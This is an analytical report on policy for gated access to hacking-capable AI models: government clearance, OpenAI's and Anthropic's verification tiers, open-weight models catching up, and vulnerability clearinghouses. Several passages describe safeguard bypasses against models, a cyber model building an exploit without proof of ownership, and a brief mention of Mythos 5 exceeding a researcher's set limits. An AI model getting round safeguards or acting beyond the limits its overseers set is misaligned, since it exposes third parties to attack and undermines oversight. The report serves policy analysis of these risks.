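On June 26, the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

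Critics on the left and right concluded that the voluntary program was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, made the same argument but allowed that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It warned that a secret process could let an administration, for instance, name its own party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the opposition.

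For practical purposes the critics seem to be right, at least for the largest American developers. The order's defenders say that it requires nothing, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. But Kessler weakened this defense when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path. A developer has to take that seriously even if it expects to win in court, because losing a new model for a few months could cost more than waiting 30 days.

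A licensing system might still be a good idea. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not equal more national security. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Some Republicans on the committee also criticized the bureau's priorities.

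### How the government has cleared partners since

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models around August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) objects that the executive branch now chooses which customers get access to these models without oversight from Congress or the public.

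The lawsuit has produced the best public evidence of how officials choose partners. On October 30, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent the group a list of 30 records, all withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 28 of them as messages to AI laboratories, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists it had received.

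So the laboratories seem to supply the candidates, and officials decide which to clear. This is quick, and the laboratory already knows something about each candidate. But it favors organizations that already buy from a leading AI company. A rural hospital or small water utility that isn't a customer would never be proposed, although the June order lists such operators among those to help. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview.

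The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Officials planned to exempt "open" models, which anyone can download, according to the press report *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so a review beforehand is the only chance to stop a dangerous one. An exemption would leave a large gap if open models keep catching up with restricted ones.

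The government has not disclosed the threshold for a covered model, the participating companies, the cleared partners or its legal reasoning. It withheld the framework partly on national-security grounds and partly under the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information. An earlier 132-page release in September revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

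Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Attackers could use a list of partners to choose targets, which is why Glasswing members had asked for confidentiality. A detailed description of the NSA's tests might help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Attackers seem much less likely to benefit from knowing how an organization can apply, who decides, how long a decision takes or how to contest a refusal.

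Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI, which measured Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, might need American permission to test later models.

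## Access by verified identity, and access to outputs only

Project Glasswing and the government's clearance process depend on lists of chosen organizations. OpenAI has mostly taken applications instead. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February 2026, gives people who verify their identity help with security work that the ordinary models refuse. Anthropic extended a similar system to its Mythos models in October. Since August it has also offered a product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and gives the customer only findings and suggested patches. These routes can reach many more defenders than an invited list. But by mid-September anyone could download, without an identity check, a Chinese model that builds exploits on its own.

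### From identity checks to Daybreak

At first, OpenAI checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a few organizations more permissive models. It said at the launch that approved users still could not create malware, steal data or test systems without permission. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised clear, objective criteria and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

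The higher tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI expected it to refuse fewer security requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit to check that a fix works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server. The user then asks for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a local test service. The user in this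 example offers no proof of owning the website, so the main protection is the vetting done before access was granted.

On August 10 OpenAI reorganized the program under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier for penetration testing and advanced research. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber. In an internal evaluation, that model completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Refusals probably explain most of that gap but not all of it, since OpenAI also reported that the new model was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits.

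The latest version, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Staying within those limits matters for a permissive model, as Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's exercise showed.

By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support, starting with American water and power utilities, local governments, small banks and other defenders with little money. It wanted them to use the subsidized access within six months. These figures measure the access OpenAI has granted or promised, but not how many flaws users have fixed.

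### What each tier unlocks

The two companies' tiers looked like this at the end of November.

| Tier | Who can apply | Newest models with fewer refusals | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Triage, malware analysis, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, plus the cyber models | Penetration testing, building exploits |
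| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organizations | Mythos 5.2 | Triage, confirming flaws, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2 | Penetration testing, building exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Mythos 5.2 | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. The company turns off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account for good. People already in the program had until October 1 to comply.

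Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Assessing that ability means judging how useful a person is, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria made in April.

Blue approval alone also leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's strongest general models. Independent researchers can use GPT-6 Astra, which found new zero-days in Irregular's tests, but they cannot have its refusals reduced. Organizations with Red approval still need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

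Anthropic is more generous to individuals here, because its Defense tier includes the newest Mythos model. Individuals apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The Red Team tier requires much more. A company's internal testing team can qualify by showing, for instance, a recognized security certificate or a bug-bounty program that has run for a year, along with evidence of the testers' skill. A small testing firm without public credentials needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and recent client work. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. It has no target for specialized applications.

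Anyone Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still makes the decision. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its rules.

### Findings and patches without the model

Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, has run on Mythos 5 since August 21 and is open to organizations on the Claude Enterprise plan. After an administrator turns it on, a user picks a source code repository to scan. Mythos 5 returns a list of flaws, each with a standard category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. The user can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. To apply a fix, the user opens Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on whatever models the organization already has. A person must review and approve every patch.

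Anthropic argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a defined product. It applies the same idea to companies that want to sell services based on its models, and it approves each service separately.

- In a managed service, a security firm's own staff use the model for a customer. The customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
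- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic requires the records to be kept so that it can look for misuse.
- Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

OpenAI also lets approved partners build its cyber models into security products and managed services. By early September, more than 35 were available or on the way.

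Output-only access can still be misused. Anthropic says Claude Security is for scanning code that the customer owns, but its announcement does not explain how Anthropic checks ownership. Anyone can quickly copy an open-source project into a private repository, and stolen source code may look much like the customer's own. A dishonest customer could scan either one and collect zero-days in software that other people use.

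The customer could also give a finding to another model and ask for an exploit. Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough idea of a fairly simple flaw to work out an attack. This is less likely to work for harder flaws, since even Mythos Preview failed to exploit most of the known flaws in *ExploitGym*. Output-only access withholds help with writing exploits, the step at which the restricted models' lead was clearest in April. How much protection that gives depends on how well unrestricted models can write exploits.

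Human approval guards against a different problem, a patch that breaks the software or only partly fixes the flaw. It works when the reviewer understands the code, so approval by an office manager at a small company adds very little protection.

### Matching access to defenders

A framework from 2025 offers a more systematic way to make these choices. It calls the aim "differential access", meaning that developers should shape access to AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It sets out three approaches, from the most open to the most restrictive:

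- *Promote access* suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them widely available and may pay or train defenders to use them.
- *Manage access* suits riskier abilities. The developer verifies users and gives different groups different levels of access.
- *Deny by default* is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a well-funded state. Only a few defenders get the model, but others may still receive services based on it.

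A developer first rates the model's hacking skill from 0, for none, to 6, for that of a well-resourced state. If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the 5 should guide the decision. The developer then sets a goal, such as fixing widely used open-source code, and rates possible recipients on maturity, meaning how well they can use the model and keep it secure, and criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them. The framework's approaches are flexible, so two careful developers could give the same model the same rating and still restrict it differently.

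Many people depend on a regional hospital, but it has few security staff, so the framework would count it as critical and immature. It could apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, and from December 15 it would need sign-in methods that resist phishing. Direct access would probably not help it much, and Claude Security would have little to scan, because the hospital has no source code for most of the software it runs. The hospital is better suited to a managed service, in which an approved firm tests its network and returns a short list of things to fix. Its software suppliers are better placed to search the code.

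The second case is a skilled researcher working alone in a country with few security companies and unreliable deliveries. Hardly anyone depends on her directly, but her findings could protect millions of users. Under the framework's scheme for people like her, a developer lets many researchers build exploits while it monitors them. In practice, she must live in a country the company serves and buy a paid plan and, for OpenAI, a compatible security key. If she does, both companies will help her confirm flaws, but they reserve most work on new exploits for organizations, so a vendor that wants a working demonstration before it pays a bounty may turn her away.

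A large software vendor can fix its own code and has the staff to secure the model, so it scores high on both tests and the framework would give it the fullest access. Anthropic's rules come close to doing the same. The vendor could give its security staff and developers Defense access, which has no default limit on users, and keep the 75 Red Team places for people whose full-time job is attacking its products. It is also an attractive target for spies, which justifies the background checks and managed devices that the higher tiers require.

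The framework warns that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Anthropic's evidence rules show how this happens unintentionally. Certificates, annual reports and long-running bounty programs are reasonable signs of competence, but large companies already have them, while a new firm in a poor country must pay to get them.

### Where identity checks fail

An identity check establishes who someone is but is weak evidence of what that person will do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. A check that stopped 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejected 5% of everyone else would admit 10 attackers and exclude 495 defenders. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many of those were legitimate, or how often approved users misuse the models. There also seems to be no independent test of the checks.

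A thief can also skip the check by taking over an account that has passed it. Physical keys make stolen passwords useless, but malicious software on an approved user's computer could still send requests while the user is signed in. Programs that automatically use a model identify themselves with a secret code, which is easier to steal. Anthropic makes Defense members replace these codes at least every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived ones on December 15. Until then, a thief could use a stolen code for up to a week, which is plenty of time to search a large program for flaws.

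Monitoring is the main defense against a stolen account or a dishonest member. Anthropic normally keeps records of what program members do, although some organizations are exempt. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its permissive models where it could not see how they were used. Monitoring is a drawback for a hospital or law firm with confidential data, but without it, approving an applicant would mean trusting them indefinitely.

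Exclusion by nationality has little to do with how trustworthy a person is. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for everyone in June because it could not check nationality. Now that many users of its strongest models have shown a passport or identity card, it could carry out a similar order more selectively. American defenders would keep their access in that case, and the researcher abroad would lose hers. (A foreign passport alone would not show that its holder is a permanent US resident and therefore exempt.)

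The most common failure is probably refusing legitimate work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Approval reduces refusals but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic tells members to expect some blocks on permitted work while it refines its safeguards, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards even in the Red tier. Defenders can respond to a refusal by switching to a less restricted model, as Madhavapeddy did, but attackers can do the same.

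### How long until anyone can download it

Restricting access to a model works only until someone releases a comparable one that people can run themselves. AISI measured how long that takes using GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. These tasks came from a set of 70 at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It was therefore 4 to 7 months behind, while downloadable models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, so testers from two governments support the 4-month figure.

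That summer, SecureWorld's *Alert* went further, placing GLM-5.2 in the same range as Mythos and treating this as a sign that restricting Mythos had not slowed adversaries much. AISI's results don't support that comparison. Mythos Preview clearly outperformed Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulated corporate attack, and GLM-5.2 did not match even Opus 4.6 on the longer exercises.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a closer match. The company announced it in August and at first gave it only to selected security partners. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. After two weeks of testing with the partners, Z.ai released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

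Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it came behind those two but ahead of the other models Z.ai tested. These are Z.ai's own comparisons, but Anthropic, an American competitor, reached a similar view. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic and dated September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged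 that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to draw that contrast, and Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards only three months earlier. The bypass rates also matter less than the finding about ability, because someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Better safeguards would have meant some extra work for a determined attacker and rather more for a casual one. On September 17, CAISI independently ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

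That was a little over five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, sooner than the earlier measurements implied. Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If downloadable models trailed that trend by another 4 to 7 months, the first to match Mythos Preview should have arrived 11 to 14 months after the announcement. Either downloadable models are catching up faster, or GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview in ways these tests don't measure. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months, which now also looks too long.

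### What gating can still achieve

GLM-5.3 does not make every attacker as capable as the best defenders. At one byte per parameter, its 320 billion parameters need about 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A criminal can rent suitable machines, but that takes money and some skill. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber are also newer than GLM-5.3, and controls on them may keep their additional abilities from most attackers for a few more months.

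Each new head start helps only if people repair software before it ends, and repairs are already far behind discoveries. An organization that gets a restricted model in its fifth month has hardly any time to confirm a flaw, fix it and get users to install the fix, so a defender whose review is slow can lose most of the benefit of being approved.

Companies that control access can also watch for misuse and cut off an account, which nobody can do with a copy on a private machine. This will catch some careless attackers, but cautious ones will use the downloadable model, so the companies will mainly be monitoring defenders.

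Some defenders may prefer a downloadable model too. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that relying on a few leading AI companies is unsafe because of cost, access and the difficulty of auditing them. The June shutdown is a good example of the access problem. But a free model isn't always the cheaper one to use. In their account, the cost of one confirmed flaw is

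(*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *π*)

The cost of each confirmed flaw is the cost of running the model plus the cost of checking its reports, divided by the number of reports that turn out to be real. Suppose a team pays $2,000 for 100 reports and spends two hours checking each at $100 an hour. If half are real, each confirmed flaw costs $440. A free model of the same quality would reduce that only to $400, while a restricted model at the original price whose reports were 90% real would reduce it to about $244. A better restricted model can therefore still be worth applying for when a free one can find similar flaws, because people's time costs more than the computing.

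An attacker can skip most of that checking, since a single working exploit may be enough. That makes it harder to justify refusing a verified defender something that GLM-5.3 can already do. The differential-access framework suggests promoting access once open models match a restricted one. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic should let verified individuals use their models for anything the best downloadable model can do, including building exploits for systems they have permission to test. The stricter checks would then apply only to abilities that are unique to newer models. Neither company appears to publish a regular comparison showing applicants which abilities those are.

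## Clearinghouses that pool AI findings

Thousands of approved users can search code with OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted models, and anyone can download GLM-5.3. Many users of these models search the same popular open-source projects and report the same flaws. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of these duplicate reports, Infosecurity Magazine reported. OpenSSL's team used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was getting around 70.

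A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and passes them on for repair. The US government and several groups of companies launched clearinghouses between May and July. These clearinghouses differ in who learns of a flaw before the public does and whose systems get protection first.

### One report, from intake to public notice

Akrites, the Linux Foundation's clearinghouse, requires people who report a flaw to suggest a patch. "Just finding the problem is not useful," its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told Infosecurity Magazine. Suppose a bank scans an open-source image library with Mythos and finds an error that lets an attacker take over a server with a malicious image. The bank would send Akrites a suggested patch along with a small exploit that proves the flaw. The rule discourages careless reports, but it also excludes people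 who can find a flaw with a model and can't write a sound fix.

A shared team of engineers ranks the report using lists of issues that Akrites' members have drawn up, so a flaw in software that no member uses could wait a long time. The engineers check that the exploit works, test the patch, and use an AI model to find other reports of the same error, which they merge with this one. They set an embargo that follows the library's disclosure policy and send the library's maintainer a single patch to review. Akrites publishes the details once the maintainer has accepted the patch and the embargo has ended. If the library has no active maintainer, Akrites has promised to act as its maintainer.

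Robinson estimated in August that about 30% of the thousands of reports Akrites had received were duplicates. If the same share of OpenSSL's mail were duplicates, removing them all would cut it from 70 messages a month to 49, still more than five times the old number. Most of the relief would therefore have to come from the tested patches.

A clearinghouse can also filter only the reports it receives. If two finders of the same vulnerability each have an independent 50% chance of using the clearinghouse, it receives both reports only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one report goes straight to the maintainer, who still has to spot the duplicate.

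A later report of a known flaw can also contain something new. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how three teams reported related flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The security companies Calif and Wiz sent their reports on August 11 and August 24. On September 18, OpenAI reported the same underlying cause, along with more ways to exploit it. A clearinghouse that discarded OpenAI's report as a duplicate might have approved a patch that blocked only some of the attacks.

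### Gold Eagle

The June executive order on frontier AI gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the White House cyber director, the NSA and CISA, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The clearinghouse was meant to find and confirm flaws, help rank and distribute patches, and coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same code. The White House announced it on July 14 as Gold Eagle.

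Treasury manages Gold Eagle, CISA helps run it, and the Defense Department contributes. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains why Treasury leads the project. The order gives the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, a consulting role, but officials do not seem to have described its daily work on Gold Eagle.

Reports come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center developed in 2020. Anyone can submit a report. The center has coordinated vulnerability disclosures for decades. A spokesman for the center's parent institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software would analyze and rank the reports and pass them to the center "for potential coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The center's staff then contact the people who can fix the flaw. According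 to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA presents Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE for handling AI findings in bulk and tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE.

Officials described a more ambitious operation at the launch. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, one official told reporters that industry and government engineers would triage and fix flaws together. The official also expected Gold Eagle to search for flaws with Mythos. The government had lifted its export controls on that model two weeks earlier. But Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to send details of flaws to the people who needed them without leaks.

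Participation is voluntary. The administration did not name the participants at launch, although Anthropic had said it would take part. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities. The government does not appear to have published figures since then on how many reports arrived, how many were real or how many led to patches.

Companies have legal reasons to hesitate before reporting flaws. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, whose renewal is still uncertain. An official told The Record that without the law the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, saw little detail about how the government would protect companies that report. He argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that firms might not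 report a flaw that has no fix yet unless they get clearer protection from lawsuits and regulators.

### What the NSA may do with a report

A company that reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle might reasonably worry that the NSA will build an exploit from it. The 2015 law, which covers vulnerability reports, offers some protection because federal agencies may use what companies share under it only for the purposes it lists. The main purpose is protecting computer systems, but the list also includes preventing terrorism, deaths and serious economic harm. An agency could argue that this allows it to use the flaw to break into a terrorist group's server.

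The law also doesn't require an agency to get the flaw fixed. The equities process should apply to flaws that officials learn about through Gold Eagle, but it can end in a decision to keep a flaw secret. No public rule written for Gold Eagle seems to keep its reports away from the government's hacking units or guarantee that the software's maker is told about every flaw. Britain's NCSC gives outsiders that guarantee, and the American government could do the same without new legislation. Until it does, a cautious company can tell the maker first, so that repairs begin whatever the agencies decide.

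### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell in May, and the software security company Chainguard announced Athena in June. Akrites followed on June 25. The three efforts share many supporters. JPMorganChase is involved in all three, and Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat are founding members of Akrites.

| | Akrites | Athena | Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
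| Who sees unpatched flaws | The finder, the response team and the project's maintainers | Chainguard and members of its coalition | The customer who reports the flaw, Red Hat and the project's maintainers |
| Who controls timing | The project, through its own disclosure policy | Chainguard and the coalition | Red Hat, in coordination with the project |
| Who pays | Members, with fees and engineers, plus a Linux Foundation fund | Chainguard and its customers | IBM, Red Hat and their customers |
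| Protected builds before the public | None announced | Yes, for members | Not ruled out |

Akrites' members pay fees in three tiers and each lend it one to ten engineers. Its fixes go to the original project, where everyone can use them. The Linux Foundation (2026) also promised to help critical infrastructure install patches "before vulnerable systems can be targeted". Some operators may hear of a fix early, depending on how Akrites carries out that promise.

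The Athena coalition began after two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, told Chainguard that they were finding more open-source flaws with frontier models than they could fix. Members put their findings into a shared platform. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and gives members rebuilt, "hardened" versions of the affected software. Members that run networks or security products can also block attacks on flaws that have no clean patch yet. The coalition then coordinates disclosure to the open-source projects.

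Lightwell's premium service is for large companies that must stay on an old version of a program. The customer needs a model such as Mythos and brings its own reports. Red Hat writes a fix for that version, checks with the project that the fix is acceptable, and delivers a signed copy to the customer. The published steps do not require a public release before delivery. In July only founding partners could use this service, but IBM and Red Hat expected to open it to others around October. Customers can buy a broader service, Lightwell Network, which supplies a continuous stream of signed software. IBM offered Lightwell Network free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nonprofit organizations and think tanks.

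### Early protection for members

Chainguard has a reasonable case for protecting Athena's members first. The members supply the findings, and many people depend on the banks and networks they run. If members had to wait for every volunteer maintainer, their systems would stay exposed to flaws they already knew about. Some would probably write private patches anyway, and Chainguard at least does that work once for the whole group.

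Until the public fix is released, everyone outside the group keeps running the vulnerable version. The protected build also adds to their risk because, like any patch, it can reveal the flaw to whoever obtains it. Athena has more than two dozen members, and many employees at each could have access to the software. The linux-distros list bans such quiet early fixes. Athena could limit the risk by setting a short maximum time between the members' build and the public fix. There seem to be no published figures on how long that takes now.

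Chainguard and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, quarreled in October over Chainguard's release of repaired software more than six hours before a planned joint release. Chainguard had the PHP patch under embargo because it distributes PHP to its customers. On October 20 the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, and PHP's team moved its release up by a day. Half an hour later Calif accidentally posted a video of an attack. Chainguard published its repaired software early the next morning. Nothing suggests that Athena was involved.

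Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he ships fixes early when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The PHP Foundation replied that its team had found no working public exploit, and called the decision a unilateral break of the embargo. Both accounts could be accurate, since attackers don't have to publish the exploits they use. Lorenc stood by the decision but apologized for the added stress on the maintainers, who were still preparing the release for everyone else. An embargo agreement could prevent some of these disputes by specifying what evidence of attacks ends the embargo and who must be told before anyone ships a fix.

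Lorenc gave another reason to doubt long embargoes. After one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, Lorenc's team used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night. By then, PHP's embargo had lasted about ten weeks from Calif's first report.

### One rich target

A clearinghouse is an attractive target for attackers because it holds vulnerabilities from many projects. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and advised American negotiators on the Wassenaar controls, asked in Cybersecurity Dive why anyone would hack a thousand projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

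A clearinghouse usually adds to the existing risk of theft, because maintainers keep their own copies of the reports. Suppose 100 projects hold ten unpatched flaws each, and an intruder has a 2% chance per year of breaking into any given project. On average, intruders steal 20 of the 1,000 flaws each year. If a clearinghouse with the same 2% risk also holds all 1,000, the average rises to about 40, and a single break-in can expose all 1,000 flaws. A clearinghouse with a 0.1% risk would add only about one flaw to the average, so good security matters more there than at any single project.

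The number of flaws in the pool depends on how quickly people fix them. When they fix flaws as fast as new ones arrive, the pool's size equals the number of new flaws per day multiplied by the average number of days each one waits. A clearinghouse that accepts 100 real flaws a day and needs 60 days to get each fixed will hold 6,000. If it cut the wait to 30 days, it would hold 3,000. If people fixed only 60 a day, the pool would grow by 3,600 in three months.

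Staffing is therefore a security problem as well as a source of delay. Moussouris thought the CERT Coordination Center had too little money to hire the analysts a program of Gold Eagle's size needs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that without more funding, vulnerability reports could wait weeks or even months.

Some of the agencies behind Gold Eagle also have poor security records. Treasury suffered three major hacks in five years and lost many of its cybersecurity leaders in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* (2025). CISA left keys to its cloud systems in a public code repository for six months, according to Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*. A break-in at Treasury might not expose reports held in VINCE, but the government has not said who can read them.

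Akrites is building its own platform on VINCE too. The two pools are separate organizations, but a flaw in their shared software might let an attacker into both. Moussouris advises such bodies to control access strictly and plan for a breach. They could also leave working exploits with the finders until an engineer needs them, and delete the details of each flaw after it is fixed. Keeping exploits out of the pool would protect the harder flaws best, since AI agents can sometimes work out how to exploit an easy flaw from a short description.

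### Whether the government needed a clearinghouse

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, sees "no need for the government to step in". He told Cybersecurity Dive that companies were already doing the job well, and that Congress had given CISA the task of warning people about vulnerabilities. He wanted the administration to rebuild the CISA staff and relationships with infrastructure operators that it had cut back. Corridor is an Athena partner, so Stamos has an interest in the private alternative. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, similarly argued for putting the money into existing groups.

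Moussouris was more hopeful and thought a clearinghouse could provide "real value" if it confirmed findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she expected researchers around the world to keep scanning whatever they liked, so Gold Eagle could coordinate only its own participants. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. She also doubted that Treasury had the kind of trust that CERT and CISA had built with researchers and maintainers over many years.

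Lorenc thought the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because people had learned to get better results from models like Mythos. If he is right, Gold Eagle's filtering matters less than Moussouris hopes, although there are still duplicate reports of real flaws. Lorenc expected most finders to go to the maintainer first and use the national clearinghouse only for problems that needed national coordination. He thought the government had a more important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it.

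Lorenc's suggestion is attractive partly because it needs much less secret information. Officials can tell a water utility which published patches to install first, and which flaws foreign hackers are using, without collecting thousands of unpatched flaws. But Moussouris points out that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each need to make repairs in a different order, and a central office doesn't know their systems well enough to set that order.

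In response to concerns about duplication, CISA said Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts. Bob Costello, the agency's former chief information officer, thought it could help local governments that can't find or assess flaws on their own. Officials also told CyberScoop that they fully supported open-source maintainers (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). That support will help maintainers more if it includes engineers or money.

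The companies behind Akrites argue that pooling was needed because separate efforts had overwhelmed maintainers with duplicate reports and conflicting patches. Lorenc warned in Akrites's launch announcement that uncoordinated fixes would split across different versions of the same software. Launching several clearinghouses within about two months could bring back some of these problems. Akrites hopes to avoid them by taking reports from Athena and Lightwell and sending fixes to the original projects. Máirín Duffy, a Red Hat engineer who works on Lightwell, told Infosecurity Magazine that she saw every effort as "additive". She may be right if the groups compare findings before they contact a maintainer.

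### Results so far

Athena has reported the largest totals. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). In early July Lorenc put the total at more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them critical or high in severity. These figures do not show how many flaws a person had confirmed. There also seems to be no count of the patches that projects have accepted, which are the ones that protect people outside the coalition.

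The financial industry's initiative, OSERA, tested a smaller version of the same idea with three banks. It repaired older versions of four widely used Java frameworks and at first released the high-risk versions only to members. If the original project could not accept a fix, OSERA maintains a public copy that includes it.

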